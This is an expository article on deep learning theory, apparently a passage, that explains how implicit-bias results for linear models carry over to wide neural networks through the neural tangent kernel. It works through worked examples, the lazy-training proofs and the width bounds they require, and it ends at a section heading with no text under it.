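# The neural tangent kernel and implicit bias: carrying results for linear models over to wide nonlinear networks

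## Linear models, implicit bias and the tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a network is a function of two inputs that measures how a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). In very wide networks, under certain conditions, the kernel hardly changes during training, and the network then behaves like a linear model, for which one can calculate where training ends.

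Implicit bias is the way a training algorithm tends to reach some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, with no explicit penalty in the loss. Mathematicians know the implicit bias of gradient descent exactly for linear models but only partly for neural networks. The tangent kernel offers a way to extend the linear results to wide networks.

### More parameters than data

A model is a function f(x, θ) that takes an input x, a list of numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and returns an output. The parameters θ are the numbers that training adjusts. In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and the parameters are the weights w. A neural network alternates weighted sums with a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each weighted sum with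 its activation is a unit, or neuron, and the number of units in a layer is the layer's width.

Training starts from examples, each an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ. A loss measures how badly the model misses the targets; for regression the usual choice is the sum of the squared errors. Gradient descent begins at some starting values θ₀, typically random, computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, takes a small step the opposite way and repeats:

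θ ← θ − h ∇L(θ)

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and h is the step size. As h goes to zero, gradient descent becomes gradient flow, which follows a differential equation. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient at each step from a few randomly drawn examples.

A model is overparametrized when it has more adjustable parameters than training examples, so that many settings fit the data exactly. The smallest case is a linear model with two weights and one training example. If the input is x = (1, 2) and the target is y = 1, the weights fit whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. The solutions form a line that includes (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (3, −1). These three all have zero training loss, but on the new input (2, 1) they predict 2, 0.5 and 5.

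Since every candidate fits the data equally well and has the same loss, the one that training reaches depends on the algorithm and its starting point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, treats this as a question of selection and uses the other common name for implicit bias, implicit regularization. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (Jin and Montúfar, 2020) includes in its definition that the selected solution has extra properties that help on new data. The neutral definition is safer, since an algorithm can also be biased towards solutions that don't help on new data.

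### The least-squares result

In linear regression, the loss is ‖Aw − y‖², where the rows of A are the training inputs, y is the vector of targets and w is the weight vector. The gradient, 2Aᵀ(Aw − y), is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by twice its current error. Every step of gradient descent therefore adds a linear combination of the training inputs to w. If w starts at zero, it stays in their span, the set of all such combinations.

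Suppose some weight vector fits the training data exactly. Then exactly one such solution lies in the span of the training inputs. The difference between any two would lie in the span and also be orthogonal to every training input, since both give the same outputs there, so it would be zero. This solution, w\*, is also the shortest, because any other solution equals w\* plus a nonzero vector orthogonal to all the training inputs, and by Pythagoras adding that vector increases the length. With small enough steps, gradient descent converges to a solution that fits the data, and since it cannot leave the span, that solution is w\*.

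A start away from zero changes little in the argument. Split w₀ into a part inside the span and a part ŵ₀ orthogonal to it. No gradient step ever touches ŵ₀. Petersen and Zech's textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the resulting statement: for a step size below 1/s², where s is the largest singular value of A (the most that A can stretch a vector of length one), the weights converge to w\* + ŵ₀. This is the fitting solution closest to the start. When no training input is a combination of the others, one can write it out:

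w∞ = w₀ + Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(y − Aw₀)

In the two-weight example, gradient descent starts at (0, 0) with step size 0.05. The model returns 0 where the target is 1, so the error is −1, the gradient is (−2, −4), and the first step leads to (0.1, 0.2). The error halves with each step, and the weights continue through (0.15, 0.3) and (0.175, 0.35) towards (0.2, 0.4). If gradient descent starts at (0, 1) instead, the model returns 2, the error is +1, and the weights move through (−0.1, 0.8) and (−0.15, 0.7) towards (−0.2, 0.6). Both paths are parallel to (1, 2), the only direction in the data. The starting point (0, 1) has a component (−0.4, 0.2) perpendicular to that direction, and training leaves it unchanged.

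On the input (2, 4), a multiple of the training input, both trained models return 2. On (2, 1) they return 0.8 and 0.2. This difference comes entirely from the component of the initial weights that remains after training. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes even this as a mild form of implicit regularization, because training at least does not enlarge that component.

In *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018), Oymak and Soltanolkotabi identify three properties of the linear case: the error shrinks at a geometric rate, the limit is the global optimum nearest to the starting point, and the path there is nearly direct. They use these properties to introduce nonlinear models, where none of the three is automatic.

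Only part of the derivation depends on the squared loss. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) points out that the updates stay in the span of the data for any loss that depends on the weights only through the linear output. The squared loss matters for the other part, the existence of a finite solution to converge to. Belkin's survey *Fit without fear* (2021) notes that in overparametrized linear regression, stochastic gradient descent from zero also reaches the minimum-norm solution, even at a fixed step size.

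Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the squared loss, which makes the minimizer unique. As λ shrinks to zero, that minimizer approaches w\*, the same solution that gradient descent from zero reaches without any penalty. This equivalence justifies the term "regularization" here.

The implicit bias depends on the algorithm. Mirror descent generalizes gradient descent by taking its steps in transformed coordinates, which are determined by a convex function called the potential. Each potential has its own bias, so the bias is a design choice. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) studies which choice gives the smallest error on new data.

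The limit also depends on how the model is parametrized, and this is the more important point for neural networks. Suppose we replace w₁ by 10u₁ in the example, leave w₂ alone, and run gradient descent on u₁ and w₂ from zero. The model can represent the same functions as before, but any change in u₁ now changes w₁ by ten times as much. The limit, in the old weights, is about (0.96, 0.02) instead of (0.2, 0.4). It is still the solution closest to the start, but distance is measured in the parameters being trained, u₁ and w₂.

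The derivation shows that the solution has minimum norm, but not that it predicts well. *Fit without fear* reviews settings in which minimum-norm solutions predict well even though they fit noisy targets exactly, and research has found conditions on the spectrum of the data under which this happens.

### The classification counterpart

In classification, each target is a label y, either +1 or −1, and a linear model predicts the sign of w·x. Training commonly uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−u)) with u = y(w·x), which shrinks as the model grows more confident in the correct label but never reaches zero. If the data are linearly separable, meaning that some w gives every training example the correct sign, then scaling up such a w always reduces the loss. No finite weights minimize the loss, so the least-squares argument, which relies on training converging to a minimizer, does not apply.

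Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens instead. The weights grow without bound, and their direction settles. For every separable dataset, every starting point and every small enough step size, after t steps

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector with yᵢ(ŵ·xᵢ) ≥ 1 on every example. The remainder ρ(t) grows at most like log log t, and for almost all datasets it stays bounded. So w(t)/‖w(t)‖ tends to the direction of ŵ. This is the maximum-margin direction. The margin is the smallest confidence yᵢ(w·xᵢ) over the training examples for a w of fixed length, and geometrically it is the distance from the separating boundary to the nearest example. The same direction solves the hard-margin support vector machine, a classical method that maximizes the margin on purpose.

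The reason is the exponential tail of the loss. Once the weights are large, an example with confidence u contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−u). If two examples have margins of 1 and 2 in the current direction and the weights are scaled by 10, their contributions are proportional to e^(−10) and e^(−20), a ratio of about 22,000. The examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, therefore supply practically the whole gradient, and w becomes a combination of them with non-negative coefficients, which is the condition that characterizes the maximum-margin solution. The initial weights stop mattering because the growing term becomes much larger than they are, whereas in least squares the part of the initial weights that training does not change remains in the solution.

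The loss falls like 1/t, but for almost every dataset the distance to the maximum-margin direction falls only like 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about a thousand but the distance only by about half. If the maximum-margin classifier gets even one validation example wrong, the logistic loss on the validation set eventually rises like log t, because the model's confidence in the wrong prediction keeps growing. This happens even while the margin improves and the error rate may be falling. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise, contrary to common practice, using the validation error rate rather than the loss to decide when to stop.

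They also tested the theory on a small synthetic dataset whose maximum-margin direction they knew to be (1, 1)/√2. Gradient descent, with and without momentum (a running average of past steps), moved towards this direction at the logarithmic rate. When they stretched one coordinate of the data by a factor of 20 and trained with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step, the model separated all the examples but had not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million passes over the data.

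Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives the standard reason for studying the margin, which is that generalization bounds exist for predictors with large margins. A theorem that training reaches the largest margin therefore also explains why the trained predictor works on new data. For networks, the growth of the weights causes a difficulty that the squared loss avoids, as discussed below under classification losses.

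### Kernels and the size of a function

A model that is linear in the raw input x can represent only straight lines and flat planes. The classical remedy is to apply a feature map φ, which turns x into a list of features φ(x), and use the weighted sum w·φ(x) as the model. This model can be nonlinear in x if the features are, but it is still linear in w, so everything about least squares holds with φ(xᵢ) in place of xᵢ.

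For a single number x, let φ(x) = (x², 2x). The training input x = 1 becomes (1, 2), and with target 1 this is the example from before. The limit from zero weights is (0.2, 0.4), which gives the curve 0.2x² + 0.8x. The limit from (0, 1) gives the curve −0.2x² + 1.2x. Both curves pass through the training point, but at x = 2 the first gives 2.4 and the second 1.6.

The kernel of a feature map is the inner product K(x, z) = φ(x)·φ(z), a measure of how similar two inputs look through the features. Here it is x²z² + 4xz. Since the minimum-norm weights are a combination Σ αⱼφ(xⱼ) of the training features, the model's output is Σ αⱼK(x, xⱼ), and the features appear only inside kernels. Fitting the data requires K(X, X)α = y, where K(X, X) is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. If that matrix is invertible, the fitted function is

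f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y

with K(x, X) the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs. This is kernel regression without a penalty, also called ridgeless. In the example K(1, 1) = 5, so α = 0.2, and K(x, 1) = x² + 4x gives back 0.2x² + 0.8x. One never needs to write the features down. There may be infinitely many of them, and the computation still involves only a matrix with one row per training example.

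Every kernel also defines a measure of a function's size, called the RKHS norm after the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the collection of functions it applies to. A function's RKHS norm is the length of the shortest weight vector that produces it. For a function of the form Σ αⱼK(x, xⱼ), the squared norm is αᵀK(X, X)α. In the example this is 0.2 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.2, which equals the squared length of the weight vector, 0.2² + 0.4². By the least-squares theorem, gradient descent from zero weights therefore finds the function with the smallest RKHS norm among all functions in the space that fit the data.

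Which functions have a small norm depends on the kernel. A function has a small norm if it relies on strong features, which need only small weights, and a large norm if it relies on faint ones. For many standard kernels the faint features are the rapidly oscillating ones, so the norm measures roughness and the minimum-norm fit is smooth. *Fit without fear* treats this as a version of Occam's razor, with the smoothest function that fits the data as the simplest explanation.

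The survey illustrates the idea with random Fourier features, which are waves with random frequencies and directions. A model that sums many such waves with trainable weights is a two-layer network with a fixed first layer. As the number of waves grows, its minimum-norm fit approaches that of kernel regression with the Gaussian kernel, which depends only on the distance between inputs. On a subset of the MNIST handwritten digits, the norm of the solution and the test error both rose until the model had just enough features to fit the data, then fell as extra parameters allowed smoother fits.

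### The linearized model

None of this applies directly to a neural network, because its output is not linear in its parameters. Each gradient step is still a combination of the vectors ∇f(xᵢ, θ), the gradients of the output with respect to the parameters, but these vectors change as θ changes, so the steps are not confined to a fixed span. Even very small networks behave differently from linear models. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) studies regression with one or two ReLU neurons on high-dimensional data and finds that the set of examples that shape the solution depends on the data, a selection that does not occur in linear models.

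The way round this is to replace the network by its linearized model, the first-order Taylor expansion in the parameters around their starting values:

f_lin(x, θ) = f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

This is a linear model with an offset. Its feature map is φ(x) = ∇f(x, θ₀), with one feature for every parameter of the network, and its weights are the changes θ − θ₀. The model is linear in the parameters but generally as nonlinear in the input as the gradient of the network.

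A toy example is the one-unit network f(x) = a(x + b)², which has a squaring activation and parameters that start at a = 1 and b = 0, so its initial output is x². Its derivatives with respect to a and b are (x + b)² and 2a(x + b), which equal x² and 2x at the start. The feature map is therefore (x², 2x) again, and the linearized model is ax² + 2bx, which is linear in a and b but quadratic in x.

We train the linearized model on x = 1 with target 2. The initial output is 1, so it has to rise by 1, and the gradient at x = 1 is (1, 2). By the same arithmetic as before, the parameters change by (0.2, 0.4), to a = 1.2 and b = 0.4. The linearized model then returns 1.2x² + 0.8x, which is exactly 2 at the training point. The toy network with the same parameters returns 1.2 × 1.4², about 2.35. The outputs differ because the expansion drops the terms in which parameter changes multiply each other,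 and these are far from negligible in a network this small.

The kernel that goes with the feature map ∇f is the neural tangent kernel:

Θ(x, z) = ∇f(x, θ)·∇f(z, θ)

It also turns up without any linearization. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, derives it in a few lines from the chain rule. Under gradient flow the parameters move along the gradients ∇f(xᵢ, θ), each weighted by the error on its example, and the effect on the output at another input x is the inner product of ∇f(x, θ) with that movement. For the squared loss this gives

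df(x)/dt = −2 Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) Θ(x, xᵢ)

The equation is exact for any network. An error on example i changes the output at x a lot when Θ(x, xᵢ) is large and has no immediate effect on it when Θ(x, xᵢ) is zero. Halverson stresses that the equation is hard to use because Θ depends on all the parameters, changes as they train, and varies with the random initialization. In the toy network, Θ(1, 1) is 5 at the start and about 15 at a = 1.2, b = 0.4. The kernel of a finite network at a given moment of training is called the empirical NTK, to distinguish it from the fixed kernel of the infinite-width limit.

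If Θ stayed fixed, the equation would be linear and would exactly describe the training of the linearized model. In the kernel regime, or lazy training, Θ stays nearly fixed because each parameter moves so little that the gradients barely change. Wide networks can train in this regime because many tiny parameter movements add up to a finite change in the output.

### Carrying linear results over to a network

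The argument from linear models to wide networks has three steps, and each can fail on its own. One step is to show that the network follows its linearized model throughout training, not only for the first few updates. With the squared loss, this requires a solution close enough to the initial parameters that the linearization stays accurate along the path to it. The proofs in the next section give conditions on width and scaling that guarantee such a solution.

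The linear theorem then applies to the linearized model. For regression, training converges to the parameters closest to θ₀ among all those that make the linearized model fit the data. The initial output f(x, θ₀) remains as an offset, like the leftover component in the two-weight example, and any description of what the network has learned must take it into account.

The last step translates this into a statement about functions. The RKHS norm of the tangent kernel does so formally, but it is hard to interpret without knowing which functions have a small norm for a given architecture and random initialization. Jin and Montúfar study this for networks with one hidden layer. They approximate the training of a wide network with that of a linear model, then describe the result in function space. For some random initializations, the change that training makes to a one-input ReLU network is close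 to a cubic spline, a smooth interpolating curve made of cubic pieces.

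## Proofs that wide networks train like their linearizations

The proofs that a wide network follows its linearized model throughout training start from the exact equation for the outputs under gradient flow. The version for the squared loss appeared above. For any differentiable loss L, the equation is

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θₜ(x, xᵢ) ∂L/∂f(xᵢ)

where Θₜ is the tangent kernel at time t and ∂L/∂f(xᵢ) is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on example i.

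If the kernel were fixed, this would be a closed system with one unknown output per training example, but Θₜ changes as the parameters train. A 2022 survey, also titled *Neural Tangent Kernel*, shows that the kernel's rate of change depends on a three-input kernel, whose own rate of change depends on a four-input kernel, and so on without end. Predicting the output exactly would therefore require solving infinitely many equations together. In wide networks, the kernel hardly changes, so the first equation is nearly enough.

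### How far each weight moves

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, explain the effect with a network that has one hidden layer and takes a single number x as its input:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼx)

Here m is the width and σ is a smooth activation such as tanh. Each input weight wⱼ starts as a random number of typical size 1. Each output weight aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. The m terms have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum has typical size √m. The prefactor 1/√m gives the initial output a typical size of about 1 at any width.

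The derivative of the output with respect to one weight is about 1/√m in size. Gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that helps, so the effects add up instead of cancelling. If all m weights move by δ, the output changes by about m × δ/√m = δ√m. To change the output by 1, each weight needs to move by only about 1/√m. That is 0.1 at a width of 100, 0.01 at 10,000 and 0.001 at a million.

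The tangent kernel of this network is an average over the units:

Θ(x, z) = (xz/m) Σⱼ σ′(wⱼx) σ′(wⱼz)

At m = 10,000, a shift of 0.01 in each weight changes each term by around 0.01, and the average by no more than that. The terms that the linearization drops are also small. The second-order term in the output is at most about ½ × (1/√m) × Σⱼδ², or 0.005, compared with a first-order change of 1.

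With the prefactor 1/m, each derivative has a size of about 1/m, so moving all m weights by δ changes the output by about δ. To change the output by about 1, each weight must therefore move by about 1, as much as its own starting size, however wide the network is. Each σ′(wⱼx) then changes substantially, and so does the kernel. This scaling leads to a different infinite-width limit, in which networks learn features.

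Practical code seldom contains either prefactor. It draws the starting weights with a variance of one over the width and trains them directly. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) point out that this produces the same training as the 1/√m form, up to a width-dependent factor in each layer's step size. Part of the prefactor's effect is therefore to rescale the step size. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler used the 1/√m form with a step size of 1.0 and compared the behaviour to that of an ordinary network of width 100 with a step size of 0.01.

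### A constant kernel at infinite width

The theorems of Jacot and colleagues concern fully connected networks of fixed depth, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer below. One theorem describes the kernel at initialization. If both layers of a one-hidden-layer network train, each unit contributes the term σ(w·x)σ(w·z) + σ′(w·x)σ′(w·z)(x·z) to the kernel, where w is the unit's vector of input weights. The kernel averages these terms over m random units, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed value as m grows. For deeper networks the limit follows from a recursion over the layers:

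Θ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, z) = Θ⁽ˡ⁾(x, z) · Σ̇⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, z) + Σ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, z)

Σ is the covariance, over random starting weights, between a layer's outputs at x and at z, and Σ̇ is the corresponding average for the derivative of the activation. The last term comes from the top layer's weights, and the product comes from the layers below. The limiting kernel depends on the depth, the activation and the variance of the starting weights, but not on the training data.

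The other theorem shows that the kernel stays at this limit during training, uniformly over any fixed time interval. It requires the activation to have a bounded second derivative and the total training signal to stay bounded. Least squares guarantees the second condition because the errors only shrink.

This founding result lets the widths go to infinity one layer after another and gives no convergence rate, so it gives no guarantee for a network of width 1,000. It also covers training only up to a fixed time, whereas implicit bias is about where training ends. A proof that covers the whole run has to deal with a circularity.

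### The bootstrap argument

The kernel stays nearly constant if the weights move little, the weights move little if the errors vanish quickly, and the errors vanish quickly if the kernel stays nearly constant. The proofs avoid this circularity with a bootstrap argument, which assumes a loose version of the conclusion and derives a stricter one.

Let r be the vector of errors on the n training examples, and let Θₜ be the n × n matrix of kernel values between the training inputs at time t. Under gradient flow on half the squared error, dr/dt = −Θₜr. Let ρ be the smallest eigenvalue of the initial matrix Θ₀. If the kernel stayed at Θ₀, the error along each eigenvector would shrink exponentially at a rate equal to its eigenvalue, so ρ would be the slowest rate.

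Assume that the matrix has so far drifted from Θ₀ by less than ρ/2, in the sense of the most it can stretch a vector. Its smallest eigenvalue is then still above ρ/2, and

d‖r‖²/dt = −2 rᵀΘₜr ≤ −ρ‖r‖²

The errors therefore shrink at least as fast as e^(−ρt/2). Each unit's weights move at a speed of at most a constant times √n ‖r‖/√m. Because this bound shrinks exponentially, the total distance they move is at most a constant times √n ‖r(0)‖/(ρ√m), however long training runs. The kernel changes by at most a constant times n times that distance, so its change falls at least as fast as 1/√m as m grows.

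For large enough m, the resulting bound on the drift is strictly below the ρ/2 that the argument assumed. If the drift ever reached ρ/2, the assumption would hold up to the first time it did, so the drift at that time would be strictly smaller than ρ/2, a contradiction. The drift therefore never reaches ρ/2, and the bounds hold for all time.

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, wrote the whole proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer, the 1/√m prefactor, fixed biases (the constants added inside each unit) and a smooth bounded activation such as tanh. With high probability over the random start, the gradient flow exists, is unique, and shrinks the squared error at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t/2), where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the expected kernel matrix. Zhu assumed the bound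 on the weights' movement in the version first submitted for review, but derived it in the final version from the argument about the first moment of failure, which informal proofs usually reduce to a remark about continuity.

The argument needs the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue to be above zero. If two training examples have the same input, the matrix has an eigenvalue of zero, and if their targets differ, no function fits both. Jacot and colleagues proved that the limiting kernel is positive definite on the unit sphere if the activation is not a polynomial, so its matrix has only positive eigenvalues when the inputs are distinct points on the sphere.

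The kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue can be positive but very small. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, analyze two unit-length inputs separated by a small angle. After rescaling, the kernel matrix has ones on its diagonal and cos φ elsewhere, where φ is the angle between the two gradients. Its eigenvalues are 1 + cos φ and 1 − cos φ, and the smaller one shrinks to zero in proportion to the angle between the inputs. In a large dataset some pairs of inputs are nearly parallel, so the smallest eigenvalue is usually very small.

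With discrete steps, the step size must also stay below a threshold. Each step of size h multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − hλ. Lee and colleagues require h < 2/(λ_min + λ_max), which keeps all these factors between −1 and 1. With eigenvalues of 0.1 and 10, the threshold is about 0.198. At h = 0.25, each step multiplies the error along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 10 by −1.5, so the error grows and the weights leave the region where the linearization is accurate.

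### From a stable kernel to the same trajectory

Even when the kernel is nearly constant, small differences between the network and its linearized model could accumulate during training. The main theorem of Lee and colleagues shows that the gap stays small in wide networks. It assumes the squared loss, hidden layers of equal width m, a limiting kernel with λ_min > 0 and a step size below the threshold. With probability arbitrarily close to 1, the largest gap between the two models' outputs over all training times is of order 1/√m. This holds at every input of length at most 1, including inputs outside the training set.

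The proof compares two differential equations. The network's errors follow dr/dt = −Θₜr and the linearized model's errors follow the same equation with Θ₀. Their difference e therefore satisfies

de/dt = −Θ₀e − (Θₜ − Θ₀)r

The first term on the right only shrinks e. The second can increase it, but at a rate at most of order 1/√m times an exponentially decaying error, so the total increase over infinite time is at most a constant multiple of 1/√m. Without the exponential decay, the bound would grow with time, and the argument would cover only finite intervals, not the end of training.

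The theorem describes one network and its own linearization. The linearized model also predicts the distribution of trained outputs across random initializations. A wide network's initial outputs are approximately Gaussian, and training a linear model with the squared loss transforms them linearly, so the trained outputs are approximately Gaussian too. For networks with one hidden layer, Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, give explicit bounds on the distance between the network's output distribution and its Gaussian approximation at any training time. These bounds shrink polynomially as the width grows.

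The squared loss is convenient because its errors decay exponentially. In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) extend the uniform bound to other losses that satisfy certain growth conditions, with an error of order 1/√m up to a logarithmic factor. The cross-entropy loss used in classification meets these conditions only with a penalty on the parameters or with softened labels.

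### Why small weight changes are not the whole explanation

Liu and colleagues object to the common explanation that wide networks behave linearly because their weights barely move, since how far the weights move depends on how one measures it. Each of the m weights changes by about 1/√m, so the whole vector of changes has length about √(m × 1/m) = 1. This length cannot shrink with width, because the parameters must move at least the distance from the initial output to the target divided by the largest length of the gradient, and neither of these depends on m.

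The curvature does shrink as the width m grows. It is measured by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to pairs of parameters. In the one-hidden-layer example, each weight appears in its own term of the sum, so the Hessian is diagonal, with entries of order 1/√m. The most it can stretch a vector is therefore also of order 1/√m. The gradient has m entries of that order, so its length is about 1. Within any fixed radius of the initial weights, the kernel changes by at most the order of the radius times the Hessian's size. Liu and colleagues prove the same scaling, up to logarithmic factors, for deep networks with a linear output layer.

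They also note that a tangent kernel is exactly constant if and only if the model is linear in its parameters, so the kernel of a finite nonlinear network can be at most approximately constant.

The proof depends on how one measures a change in the parameters. Zhu calculated that if one uses the largest component, the Hessian's size grows like √m, and the usual Taylor estimate gives an error that grows with width. With Euclidean length, the estimate gives the expected 1/√m error. Both calculations concern the same networks, so the growing error comes from the method of proof.

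The curvature argument also shows that some wide networks do not become linear. If a nonlinear function g is applied to the output f of a wide network, the Hessian of g(f) contains the term g″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ. The size of this term is g″(f) times the squared length of the gradient, which does not vanish as m grows, so the kernel of g(f) keeps changing even though every weight moves very little. A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network has a similar effect, even if that layer is linear. The outputs of its few units change during training by an amount that does not shrink as m grows, and the layers above depend on them nonlinearly.

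Networks whose tangent kernel changes during training can still reach zero loss. The error equation guarantees this as long as the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays bounded away from zero, however much the kernel changes otherwise. Liu and colleagues construct wide networks that provably train this way. Fast convergence is therefore not evidence that a network follows its linearization.

### Scale as the cause of laziness

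Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argue that linear behaviour is not specific to wide networks, or to networks at all. They compare two effects of one small gradient step, the relative fall in the loss and the relative change in the model's derivative. Training is lazy if the loss falls substantially before the derivative changes. For the squared loss, this happens when

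κ = ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖Df(θ₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here f(θ₀) stands for the initial outputs on the training inputs, and Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives with respect to the parameters. Roughly, κ compares how far the outputs have to travel with how far they can travel before the linear approximation breaks down. A small κ is sufficient for laziness but not necessary.

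Now multiply the output by a constant α and train αf instead. The criterion becomes

κ = (1/α) ‖αf(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖Df(θ₀)‖²

If the initial output is zero, κ falls like 1/α. The width appears nowhere in this calculation.

The one-unit network from before, a(x + b)² with a = 1 and b = 0 at the start, shows the effect with only two parameters. We subtract its initial output x² so that the model starts at zero, multiply the difference by α, and train on x = 1 with target 1. The linearized model fits the target when a rises by 0.2/α and b by 0.4/α. The table gives the nonlinear model's output at those parameters.

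| α | a | b | Output (target 1) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.352 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 0.04 | 1.032 | 0.065 |
| 100 | 1.002 | 0.004 | 1.0032 | 0.0065 |

Each tenfold increase in α cuts the error by a factor of about ten.

Without the subtraction, scaling up the output does not make training lazy, because it also scales up the initial error. If x² stays in the model and the target is 2, as in the earlier example, the initial output is α. For α = 100, the output must fall from 100 to 2, so the underlying network must lose nearly all of its initial value. κ is then about 0.65, 0.52 and 0.63 for α = 1, 10 and 100.

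The theorems of Chizat and colleagues make this precise for gradient flow. They divide the loss by α², since a larger output would otherwise speed up training. If the initial output is zero, then over any fixed training time the parameters move by an amount of order 1/α, and the outputs of the model and its linearization differ by an amount of the same order. This does not require the loss to be convex, but the constants can grow exponentially with the training time. For the squared loss, they prove a bound that instead grows like the square of the number of steps. The 1/α bound holds for all time if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as much as some fixed parabola, and if the derivative at the start is rich enough to produce any small change in the training outputs. The second condition is again the requirement that the smallest eigenvalue be positive.

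Width then enters as one way to make κ small. For a two-layer network with prefactor α(m) and random units whose average output is zero, the expected κ is at most of order

1/√m + 1/(m α(m))

With α(m) = 1/√m, both terms equal 1/√m, and the network becomes lazy as it widens. With α(m) = 1/m, the second term equals 1 at every width. This agrees with the calculation of how far each weight moves.

Liu and colleagues dispute that rescaling explains the original tangent-kernel results. In those networks the initial output is about 1, not zero, and the distance to the targets does not shrink. κ is small there because the Hessian is small compared with the gradient. They add that multiplying the model by a large α amounts to dividing the targets by α, which nobody does in practice. Both accounts fit the formula, which is a product of the two factors, and the two-layer calculation by Chizat and colleagues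 also relies on the size of the derivatives. The disagreement is mostly about which factor to call the cause. Both sides accept that a narrow model can be lazy and that a wide one need not be. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, attribute the regime to the relationship between initialization scale, learning rate and width.

The initial output can be made zero in several ways. Zhu draws half of the hidden units at random, copies each one, and gives the two copies output weights of +1 and −1. Their outputs cancel, so the network initially returns exactly zero for every input. Their gradients do not cancel, so the kernel does not vanish, but it averages over only m/2 independent units. Zero initial output also removes the offset that a random initial function leaves in the trained model.

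### How wide is wide enough

Orders of magnitude such as 1/√m hide the constants. Zhu worked them out for tanh networks. With inputs of length at most 1 and targets of typical size 1, the condition that keeps the kernel from drifting comes to roughly

m > 450,000 n⁴/λ₀⁴

For 16 random examples on the sphere in eight dimensions, numerical estimates of λ₀ range from 0.048 to 0.066 over ten draws of the examples. The width the proof requires is about 5.4 × 10¹⁵ units at the smallest of these values and 2.5 × 10¹⁵ at the median. For 32 examples in 16 dimensions, the corresponding widths are about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ and 1.0 × 10¹⁶. Keeping the initial kernel close to its average requires only about 2 × 10⁸ units for 16 examples. Almost all of the excess comes from the bootstrap. In suitable experiments, real networks follow their linearizations closely at widths of a few thousand, so the proof's bounds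 are far larger than the width that training needs.

Part of the looseness comes from using the smallest eigenvalue, which allows for the whole error lying along the slowest eigenvector. Marreddy and Liu find that in practice, for most of the spectrum, the squared component of the label vector along an eigenvector is roughly proportional to the squared eigenvalue, so the network has little to learn in the slow directions. They prove this alignment for two nearby inputs with similar labels. Assuming a corresponding alignment for the errors, they derive a convergence bound that depends on all the eigenvalues. On 1,000 images, this bound closely follows the training curve of a convolutional network, while the older bound is almost flat. The new bound still assumes a sufficiently wide network.

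Other work, reviewed in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), has lowered the width requirement. Early analyses of gradient descent needed a width of order n⁶/λ₀⁴. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi later required only that the square root of the number of parameters exceed n, the number of examples. For 10,000 examples, n⁶ is 10²⁴, while their condition requires about 100 million parameters. For the logistic loss and two-layer ReLU networks, Ji and Telgarsky proved convergence at a width that grows only like a power of log n. Their proof uses the fact that multiplying the hidden weights by a positive constant multiplies the output by the same constant, which is not true of deep networks.

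The newest theorems that reduce the required width do not show that the network stays near its linearized model. *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) proves fast convergence within a local region at a width that grows with the cube of the depth but not with the number of examples. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) allows ordinary step sizes and requires only one block near the output to have width proportional to the number of examples. But it proves convergence only to the neighbourhood of a stationary point, which need not be a global minimum. Both theorems help explain why training works at realistic widths, but neither identifies which solution training reaches among the many that fit the data, so they cannot be used to extend the minimum-norm result from linear models to these networks.

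### What depth does to the kernel

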